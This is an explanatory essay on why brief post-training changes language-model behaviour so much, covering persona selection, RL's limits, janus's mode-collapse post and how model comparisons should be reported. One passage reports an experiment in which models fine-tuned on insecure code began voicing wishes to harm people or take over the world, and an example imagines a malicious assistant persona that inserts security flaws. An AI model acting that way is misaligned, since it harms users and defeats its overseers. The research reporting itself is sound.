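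OpenAI's safety measurements compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, so they can't show how much safer RLHF made GPT-4 than its own base model. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Both models had been through post-training, and the differences include any effect of GPT-4's new pretrained network. Ordinary RLHF had barely changed GPT-3's default toxicity on the same collection of prompts, so GPT-4's improvement may owe more to the added safety training, the new network or both than to ordinary RLHF.

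## Why a short stage of training changes behaviour so much

Labelers wrote only about 550,000 tokens of responses for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning, roughly one for every half million tokens of GPT-3's pretraining. Reinforcement learning added some 256,000 responses that the model generated. Yet labelers strongly preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for such a large effect. The first is that a base model can already give good answers, and post-training only has to make them likely. The second is that a base model can write as many different speakers, and post-training settles it on one, a helpful assistant. The third is that reinforcement learning teaches a model things it could hardly do before. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they sometimes predict different results.

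### Bringing out existing answers

The first explanation is that a base model already assigns some probability to good answers, and that very little information is needed to make them its usual answers. Zhou and colleagues (2023) stated a well-known version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in their paper on the LIMA model. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users.

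*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) brings together the evidence for that hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples to train a base model to follow instructions well. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains only a small set of added parameters, less than 1% of the network's total. Lin and colleagues (2024) got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt, without changing any weights. GPT-4's nearly equal exam averages with and without RLHF also fit the hypothesis.

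To put such findings on one scale, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much someone has to add to a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : P scores at least δ on T when it can use θ }

where P is a computer program that may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights. Programs store prompts and examples in compressed form, using the model's own predictions, so a token to which the model gives probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% costs one bit, and a very predictable one costs almost nothing.

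The programs can be very short. Three base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Another program of about 500 bytes improved the English-to-French translations of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, raising its score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations.

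Higher scores required much longer programs. The researchers' best GSM8K score with the 7-billion-parameter base model was 67.6%, which took a program of about 625 kilobytes. For SmolLM3, the smallest model, scores leveled off only at 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the network itself at 16 bits per parameter, so such a program is practically a new set of weights. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes hardly changed either model's score. By this measure, the base model could already reach a good score, but only with a long program, and post-training put most of what that program had to contain into the weights.

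Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. They argue that if the knowledge were already there, a few examples should be enough to bring it all out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score, which the original hypothesis never specified. This is fair, but they also concede that they have no principled way to decide how short a program, or how high a score, makes adaptation superficial. Without such a limit, no result on a single task could refute the hypothesis.

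Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is hard to explain as easier access to abilities the base model already had. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, and the researchers may have missed better programs for the base model. Their measure also leaves out the work of finding a program, which can be large even when the program is short.

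*Represented but misread* (2026) raises another objection to the hypothesis. It examined a kind of judgment about texts that became worse after post-training. From the middle of the network onward, the researchers could swap a text's internal states between the base and post-trained versions without changing the judgment, so the two versions represented the text in much the same way. But post-training had changed weights in the early layers and altered how the model used the text when processing the question. The hypothesis therefore held for what the models represented, but the change in how they used those representations went beyond the format of the answer.

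### One speaker out of many

The second explanation starts from the variety of people who wrote the pretraining data. A network predicts a text better if it can pick up clues about who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. If c is the text so far, u the next passage and z a persona, a base model's prediction is a mixture

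p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(u | c, z)

where the sum runs over all personas. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes base models in this way. A post-trained model can no longer take on whatever personality suits the context, according to that paper, because developers want one consistent voice.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, gives the fullest statement of this idea. It argues that post-training selects and refines one persona, called the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and training on it makes the Assistant more like that character.

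A little training may be enough because it changes what kind of character the network expects the Assistant to be. Suppose a network gives a 95% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer, who would put a security flaw into code 1% of the time, and 5% to its being a malicious one, who would do so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example with such a flaw raises the probability of malice to 72%, and a second raises it to 99%. Training adjusts weights in small steps and doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so real models need more examples, but a few informative ones can still change behaviour considerably.

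An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) fits this account well. They trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. In the example above, a conscientious programmer would write insecure code on request about as readily as a malicious one, so the probability of malice would stay near 5%.

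In some experiments, the training data contained no examples of the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits carried over to the assistant. For example, helpful and friendly characters in some stories brought up crows in response to a trigger, and the assistant learned to do the same.

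Researchers have also found traces of personas inside networks. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the internal states of several models that tracks how far a model is acting as the assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the base versions of these models have it too, where it seems to represent assistant-like people, such as helpful professionals. During a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end of this direction.

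The Assistant may still be more than just another character the model can play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that a core of the Assistant's internal features stays active when a tuned model plays a role in conversation, but not when the same model writes about a character in a story. If the Assistant were an ordinary character, we wouldn't expect this core to stay active while the model played another one.

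Marks and colleagues discuss several observations that seem to contradict their account. For instance, when asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself, which few people would do. The researchers suggest that the network failed to portray a consistent character, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This is plausible, but the same explanation could fit almost any strange behavior, which makes the account hard to refute. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding mostly evidence that supports the account.

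*The persona selection model*, discussed on LessWrong, leaves open how much of an assistant's behavior the persona explains. The discussion also raises the question of whether models will stay persona-like as developers increase reinforcement learning. One commenter was especially concerned about reinforcement learning eventually using more computing power than pretraining.

### Can reinforcement learning teach something new?

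Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can raise math scores by a large amount, which looks like learning. Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

As Clay and colleagues summarize the finding, the trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts increased. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that training sometimes reduced the range of problems a model could solve with many attempts.

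Suppose a test has 100 problems. A base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 90 problems and no chance on the rest, while the trained model always solves 70 and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 9 on average and the trained model solves 70. With 15 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 71 on average, while the trained model still solves 70. The effect was milder in the Olmo 3 models on grade-school math, where the base model made up most of its deficit with 16 attempts per problem.

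Researchers can also get good results from a base model by sampling it differently. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites Karan and Du (2025), who raised the probability of each complete response to a power greater than 1 and rescaled the results. Without any further training, this method came close to the performance of reinforcement learning on a set of 500 math problems.

Their method reshapes the probabilities of complete responses, whereas lowering the temperature reshapes them one token at a time. Suppose 60% of responses start with a guess, spread evenly over ten different answers, and 40% start with a calculation that always ends the same way. Raising the probabilities of the opening tokens to the fourth power increases the share of guesses to 84%. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete responses instead increases the share of calculations to 99.5%, because each guessed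 answer had a probability of only 6%.

Success in many attempts can also be luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. A base model that catches up only after very many attempts may not have reasoned its way to the answer. Wen and colleagues (2026), among others, argue that reinforcement learning on checkable answers improves a base model's reasoning.

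### The base model barrier

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how severe this limit is in a simplified setting with four main assumptions:

- Training changes only the last layer of the network, and the features that feed into it stay fixed.
- Every response has N tokens from a vocabulary of k tokens.
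- Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the model earns a reward of 1 only if its whole response matches.
- Some setting of the last layer scores every correct next token higher than all alternatives by at least a margin γ, provided the tokens before it are correct.

If the base model gives the correct response with probability α, training can bring the error down to ε with a number of scored responses that grows roughly as

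(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

apart from logarithmic factors. For a model that picks every token at random, α is 1/kᴺ. With 32 possible tokens and 128 positions, as in one of the simulations, 1/α is about 5 × 10¹⁹².

The average error over all prompts therefore depends on the prompts where the base model is weakest. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, in the worst case, even the best algorithm that learns only whether whole responses are right may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the response to bring the error well below the base model's. They call this the base model barrier.

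The barrier disappears if the model also receives feedback after each token on whether the response is correct so far. In the worst case, the number of checks grows roughly as (N·k + 1/ε)/γ², and N·k is only 4,096 in the example. In the simulation, the base model's probability of giving the correct response was below 10⁻¹² for four of the 32 kinds of prompt. Rewarding whole responses left that probability near zero for all four, while rewarding each step raised their average.

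Real networks may do better than the theorem suggests, because reinforcement learning usually changes all their layers and most questions have many acceptable answers. Practice on easier problems may also make the right answer to a harder one more likely, until it turns up often enough to earn a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training needs outside structure of this kind when a model never solves a problem by itself.

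### Experiments with partial credit

Clay and colleagues tested the role of the starting probability directly. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned copies of each model on a movie quotation to make it more likely. The reward depended on whether the exact quotation appeared. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples in which each model produced it.

| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Fine-tuned copy, before | Fine-tuned copy, after |
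|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

Training succeeded almost completely when the starting probability of producing the quotation was 3.5%, but made almost no progress when it was 0.3%. With partial credit for text close to the quotation, however, Qwen3-1.7B rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%.

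Clay and colleagues found a similar effect with one AIME problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. The rate was 10.2% after training that rewarded only the right answer, and 92.2% after training that gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. Some of the model's solutions combined the steps differently from the reference solution. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviors that a base model almost never shows, if the reward is detailed and accurate enough.

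The results support a weaker conclusion, because the gains from partial credit started from success rates of about 0.5% and 3.9%, which are low but clearly above zero. When the researchers first trained the math model away from the right answer until its success rate was 0%, partial credit didn't raise that rate, although the model learned some of the intermediate steps. The model was also already instruction-tuned, so its 3.9% doesn't show what a base model could do. Whoever designs such a reward has to know the steps of the solution, so part of what the model learns comes from the designer. The experiment used only one problem, so it can't show whether the model learned a method or just this solution.

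### An answer that appears once in 10,000 samples

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 samples and, after training, almost every time. By the theorem's standard, the answer was within the base model's range, because 10,000 is tiny compared with 10¹⁹². But InstructGPT's training used each prompt only about eight times, so such an answer would have a 0.08% chance of appearing even once. An equally rare general habit, such as asking the user to clarify a request, would appear about 26 times in 256,000 responses. Reinforcement learning is therefore much more likely to pick up a rare habit than a rare answer to a particular question.

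The KL penalty would not be the main obstacle to making a rare right answer common. With a penalty coefficient β of about 0.11, a reward of one point for the right answer raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 50% at the exact optimum. InstructGPT's penalty was weaker, with a β of 0.02.

Whether the trained model has a new ability depends on why the answer was rare. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, getting it once in 10,000 samples is worse than guessing, so the base model showed no ability. But the same rate could come from a problem that needs ten steps in a row, each of which the model gets right 40% of the time, since 0.4¹⁰ is about 1 in 10,000. Raising each step to 95% would raise the success rate for the whole problem to 60%. In that case, the model could already do every step, and training made the complete solution common by making each step more reliable. This is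 one way a short stage of training can have a large effect.

How much training helps a user depends on whether a program can check the answer. If it can, the user could draw 10,000 samples from the base model and have a 63% chance of finding a correct one, so training mainly saves computation. Without a checker, the user could not tell the correct answer from thousands of wrong ones, so training provides answers they could not get from the base model.

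Performance on new questions is a better test of whether training has added an ability than the base model's probability of answering correctly. Identifying one sample out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, so a model can learn a single answer from very little information. But the right sample differs for each question, so memorized answers don't help with new ones. If training on some problems makes a model reliable on others that the base model also solved once in 10,000 attempts, it has learned a way to find right answers, and it seems reasonable to call that a new ability. If it improves only on the training problems, it has memorized their answers.

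### Where the explanations predict different results

If post-training only brings out answers the base model can already give, sampling the base model often enough and keeping the best response should match the tuned model. If reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, the tuned model should solve some problems that the base model never does. Experiments that draw many samples per problem mostly support the first prediction when the reward depends only on the final answer. But no finite number of samples can show that a base model never solves a problem. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples, so Qwen3-8B's 0.00% in the quotation experiment doesn't show that the probability is zero. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B with its base version using 64 samples per problem, which would miss such an answer more than 99% of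 the time.

Side effects help to test the character account. Training a model to write insecure code can also change what it writes about world domination, but this side effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code. If training only made particular answers more likely, there would be no obvious reason for the first result. The second would be even harder to explain, since the model learns to write the same code either way. The character account predicts both results, but it does little to explain why a model gets better at algebra.

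A model's ability to recognize its own writing is hard to explain as either the selection of answers or the selection of a character. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can tell when they are producing text themselves, while base models cannot. Earlier studies found that some post-trained models could also pick out their own past writing. Post-training may have created this ability, or it may have made the task easier, because tuned models write in a much less varied style. Testing whether a base model can learn to recognize its tuned version's writing from a few examples would help distinguish these possibilities.

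## What goes wrong when the model is not named

In November 2022, the LessWrong user janus published a post about strange behavior in text-davinci-002, titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Janus later shortened the title to "Mysteries of mode collapse" because text-davinci-002 turned out not to have been trained with RLHF.

### What janus saw and how the mistake arose

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, the model gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer. It often assigned more than 99% probability to a single token. Davinci's replies varied much more.

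Janus also edited replies partway through and let the model continue from the edit at temperature 0. After most small edits, the next few words changed but the reply still reached the same conclusion, in one case word for word. Janus called these endings attractors and had found none in the base model, even at low temperatures.

Another test was to ask for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the other numbers. Text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%, depending on the prompt.

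Janus had no direct evidence that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF, only reasons to expect its behavior from a model that was. RLHF seemed a good explanation because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities. The attractors also looked to janus like the product of training on whole outcomes instead of single tokens.

The InstructGPT paper described RLHF, but OpenAI then used the InstructGPT name to sell models trained with FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Janus spent months telling dozens of people about odd behavior "due to RLHF", and nobody objected. Janus's post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, thanks people at OpenAI for useful discussions. Janus doesn't remember how the assumption became a certainty, but may have taken the silence of people who seemed to know as confirmation. The correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, appeared on 19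 November.

The observations still hold after the correction, because they describe what text-davinci-002 did, regardless of how OpenAI trained it. Tuning is still the likely cause. Janus had compared the model with davinci, which is not its base, but found that code-davinci-002, the probable base, gave random numbers very similar to davinci's.

The inference about reinforcement learning fails because FeedME never rewards a model for an outcome, so the attractors can't be evidence of what outcome-based training does. RLHF may have influenced the model indirectly, through the model-written responses that FeedME used, but the post can't show that it did.

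Janus also mentions two models that researchers had actually optimized against a reward model. One summarized Reddit posts, and nearly all its summaries followed a single template, complete with misspellings. The other was rewarded for positive sentiment. According to Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, its stories inevitably ended up at a wedding party. In one case it broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. These models are better evidence about RLHF, but both were far too heavily optimized, so we may learn little from them about a normal training run.

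### A second test with text-davinci-003

Once OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, outsiders could compare the two kinds of tuning. In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, published such a comparison, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*.

They measured the entropy of each model's next token after a request for a random number, a measure Ouyang and colleagues had used in their tests of social bias. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. An even spread over the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 gives 6.7 bits, while a 70% probability on 97, with the rest divided evenly among the other numbers, gives 2.9 bits. OpenAI's API did not return the probability of every token, so the researchers could only give a range for each model's entropy.

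On janus's original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not share text-davinci-002's fixation on 97. Across four prompts, the base model, the FeedME model and the RLHF model showed no consistent order in entropy. On another prompt the base model had the lowest entropy, although text-davinci-002 apparently did not answer it with a number in the right range.

The researchers also repeated one of janus's writing experiments. Janus had asked text-davinci-002 to continue a story told by a lawyer hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and the narrator kept leaving almost at once. In the new test, which used the base model davinci, the narrator also left in six of the first ten continuations, and three others fell into endless repetition. But the researchers used a temperature of 0.3, at which a continuation twice as likely as another becomes ten times as likely. The result shows that leaving was a likely continuation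 for davinci too, but not that the narrator would have left as often at a higher temperature.

The post suggests that the KL penalty may protect an RLHF model from collapse, since ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. This argument is weak when applied to OpenAI's models, because InstructGPT's penalty was small and kept the model close to a version that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. If that version had lost its variety, staying close to it would not restore it. The researchers themselves say that the mathematical limit they cite may be too loose to matter.

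One of readers' two main objections was that the post, which set out to correct a mistake about one model's training, had used the wrong base model. The researchers had first used davinci as the base model for their entropy measurements, although text-davinci-002 and -003 descend from code-davinci-002. They then added code-davinci-002 and made it the main comparison.

The other objection was that the entropy of a single token can miss the kind of sameness people complain about. Suppose a story has 20 places where a model chooses between two equally likely words, and every version ends at a wedding. The choices add up to 20 bits, or about a million different texts, but the entropy of the ending is zero. The commenter who raised this point had tried to get Japanese-style poems from text-davinci-002, which varied its topics and forms easily, and from text-davinci-003, which produced only greeting-card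 verse. One of the researchers replied that they had tried to compare whole texts by meaning, using an OpenAI model that turns texts into lists of numbers, but had given up when it placed similar texts far apart.

The entropy results are good evidence that RLHF does not generally cause a fixation on 97, but weak evidence that it preserves variety. Later experiments with known training data found that RLHF can reduce variety further after supervised fine-tuning.

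### "GPT-3" in psychology

Researchers have given GPT-3 psychological tests designed for people. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) used twelve classic short problems and four longer experiments. A program generated the longer experiments afresh, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

In one experiment, GPT-3 chose repeatedly between two slot machines with uncertain payouts. It earned an average of 2.72 points less per choice than it would have by always choosing the better machine, while people earned 3.24 less. But unlike people, it did not try the less familiar machine more often when it had more turns left to use what it learned.

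In their article, Binz and Schulz call the model only "Davinci", the largest of the four they list: Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci. Their preprint (Binz and Schulz, 2022) gives 20 June 2022 as the date they accessed OpenAI's API. By then OpenAI offered both base and instruction-tuned models in those four sizes, so "Davinci" could mean either the original davinci or text-davinci-002.

Binz and Schulz write that GPT-3 did well "despite being only taught to predict future word occurrences" on text from the internet and books. This is true of davinci, but text-davinci-002 had also learned from people's demonstrations of how to carry out requests, which could have helped it follow the rules of an experiment. They attribute the lack of exploration to language models learning passively from text. That explanation applies to either model, because FeedME also trains on fixed text.

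Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the original models through OpenAI's API. But *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, includes the slot-machine task and another of the four experiments. Researchers could run *CogBench* on the base and tuned versions of an open model to see which results depend on tuning.

There is more evidence on another of Binz and Schulz's findings, that GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which measures whether people stop to check their first thought. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tested many models on 150 new problems of this type. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The tempting answer for the rice cooker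 is $160, and the right one is $80. They also asked 50 questions with a false premise, such as where whales have their gills.

The paper's abstract refers to "GPT-3", but the body specifies text-davinci-003 for the main experiments. The table gives results for some of the models. The middle columns show the number of right answers, and the last column shows the share of tempting wrong answers.

| Model | Post-training | CRT problems (of 150) | False premises (of 50) | Tempting answers |
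|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | None | 23 | 5 | 56% |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 11 | 3 | 82.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 8 | 5 | 88% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 8 | 13 | 83% |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | Chat tuning, including RLHF | 117 | 42 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 148 | 46 | 2% |

Hagendorff and Fabi did not test davinci, so their results do not show how often the GPT-3 base model falls for these questions. The nearest substitute is BLOOM, a base model whose full version is about as large as GPT-3. It gave the tempting answer 56% of the time and a different wrong answer 30% of the time. All 23 of its right answers on the CRT came from problems where the right number already appears in the question, so some may have been lucky repetitions. BLOOM's results suggest that a base model makes the same kind of mistake, but less consistently. Tuning does not explain the whole difference,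 since text-curie-001, a smaller instruction-tuned model, gave the tempting answer only 33.5% of the time.

The paper also lists RLHF among the likely reasons for the improvement in ChatGPT and GPT-4. But text-davinci-003 also had RLHF, and it solved as many CRT problems as text-davinci-002, which did not. It improved only on questions with false premises. RLHF by itself therefore can't explain the jump from 8 right answers to 117, although OpenAI may have changed the data or the amount of training. A reader who took "GPT-3" to mean a model without RLHF would miss this problem.

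Even within one research group, the model's name has varied. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) write "GPT-3" in the abstract of *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. The group's later paper cites what appears to be the same preprint under a title that ends in "GPT-3.5". Both names are defensible for text-davinci-003, so neither identifies the model precisely enough.

### When the model behind a name changes

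The commenter who complained about text-davinci-003's poems at first much preferred GPT-4, but withdrew the praise in a later edit. They could not tell whether OpenAI's updates had made the poems worse or their first impression had been too generous. Saved outputs from a fixed snapshot, with the prompts and settings, would have let them check.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Half the numbers were prime, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The June result could therefore reflect a strong tendency to give one answer, and the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much mathematical ability had changed.

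They also found that far less of the June snapshot's code ran without editing. The snapshot had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which a chat window uses for display but which stop a program from running. The update broke software that ran the model's output directly, though it may have been an improvement for people reading the code in a chat window. A report that "GPT-4" passes or fails such a test is incomplete unless it names the snapshot.

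### Prompts that suit one kind of model

Whether davinci or text-davinci-002 is better at generating random numbers depends on the prompt format, so testing only one format can mislead. In a question-and-answer format, davinci's numbers were more evenly spread. But when janus made the prompt look like a session with a Python program that prints a random number, text-davinci-002 did better than davinci. Putting the same code inside a chat removed most of the benefit.

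Janus describes a similar case from Twitter, where Riley Goodside, a well-known prompt writer, asked "GPT-3" what letters of the alphabet look like. The answers combined rectangles and lines with little connection to the real shapes, which suggested that the model didn't know what letters look like. Janus guessed from the repetitive style that the model was text-davinci-002. A few examples in the prompt, each describing a letter in a different way, were enough to get fairly accurate descriptions from it. The failure came from how text-davinci-002 responded to a question without examples, and does not show what GPT-3 had learned about letters.

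The CRT results depend on the prompt too. For text-davinci-003, Hagendorff and Fabi put the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" around each problem, which invites an immediate answer. The chat models got the problem without those labels and with OpenAI's standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so they may have been more inclined to work through the steps. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on the CRT from 5.3% to 18%. With 45 solved examples before each question, it answered 77.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 79.5% for ChatGPT without examples. The large gap in the table therefore measures how the models respond without solved examples or a request to think step by step.

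Solved examples can also make a problem easier than the researchers intended. CRT problems of the same type share a structure, so a model can copy the method from the examples. The examples also helped with the false-premise questions, which have less in common, so simple copying does not fully explain the improvement.

### Base models that have read chatbots

The pretraining data of a recent base model may include instructions and chatbot replies. If even 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set consists of conversations with assistants, the model is trained on a billion tokens of them, about 1,800 times as many as in the labelers' responses used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning. The effect need not be 1,800 times as large, because the model also has to predict all the other text in the set. But it will have had plenty of opportunity to learn how an assistant replies.

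Chatbot text in pretraining data can make post-training look less important than it is. Suppose a base model trained without such text answers 20% of bare questions and its tuned version answers 95%. If adding chatbot text raises the base model's score to 60%, the measured effect of tuning falls from 75 points to 35, even though the tuned version still answers 95%. The slight preference for the number 7 in the base versions of Llama 3.1 could come from people, who also favor 7, or from the output of earlier chatbots with the same preference.

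Researchers can reduce the problem by using a base model whose data ends before late 2022, or one whose developer has published the pretraining data. Otherwise, they can at least report how often the base model answers a bare question and how often it describes itself as an AI assistant.

### What a comparison should state

Anyone who compares two language models should give readers enough information to identify the models and repeat the test:

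- the exact name of each model and its dated snapshot, for example gpt-4-0613 instead of GPT-4
- the training stages that the developer has documented, and any that remain unknown
- the complete prompt, including solved examples and instructions that the user doesn't see
- the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of outputs for each prompt, and whether anyone selected among them
- the date of the test and, for a base model, the date when its pretraining data ends

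Sampling settings are easy to overlook, but they can hide differences between models. At temperature 0, a model that gives its most likely answer 51% probability produces the same output as one that gives that answer 99%. Binz and Schulz used temperature 0 for most of their experiments, so their printed answers could not have shown the concentration of probability that janus saw at temperature 1.

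A writer can also say that a detail is unknown. If janus had written that the training of text-davinci-002 was uncertain, the title would have needed no correction, and somebody might have asked OpenAI about it sooner.

Consider the claim "GPT-3 fell for trick questions, but RLHF taught GPT-4 to avoid them." With the details from Hagendorff and Fabi's paper, it becomes:

In a study published in June 2023, text-davinci-003 correctly answered 10.5% of 200 trick questions and gpt-4 correctly answered 97%, both at temperature 0. Both models had RLHF, but their prompts differed. The prompts for text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned model, had "Question:" and "Answer:" around each question. The prompts for gpt-4, a chat model, had OpenAI's default instruction and no labels. With 45 solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 correctly answered 77.5%. The paper does not specify the gpt-4 snapshot.

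The new version drops the credit to RLHF, because both models had it, and makes no claim about davinci.
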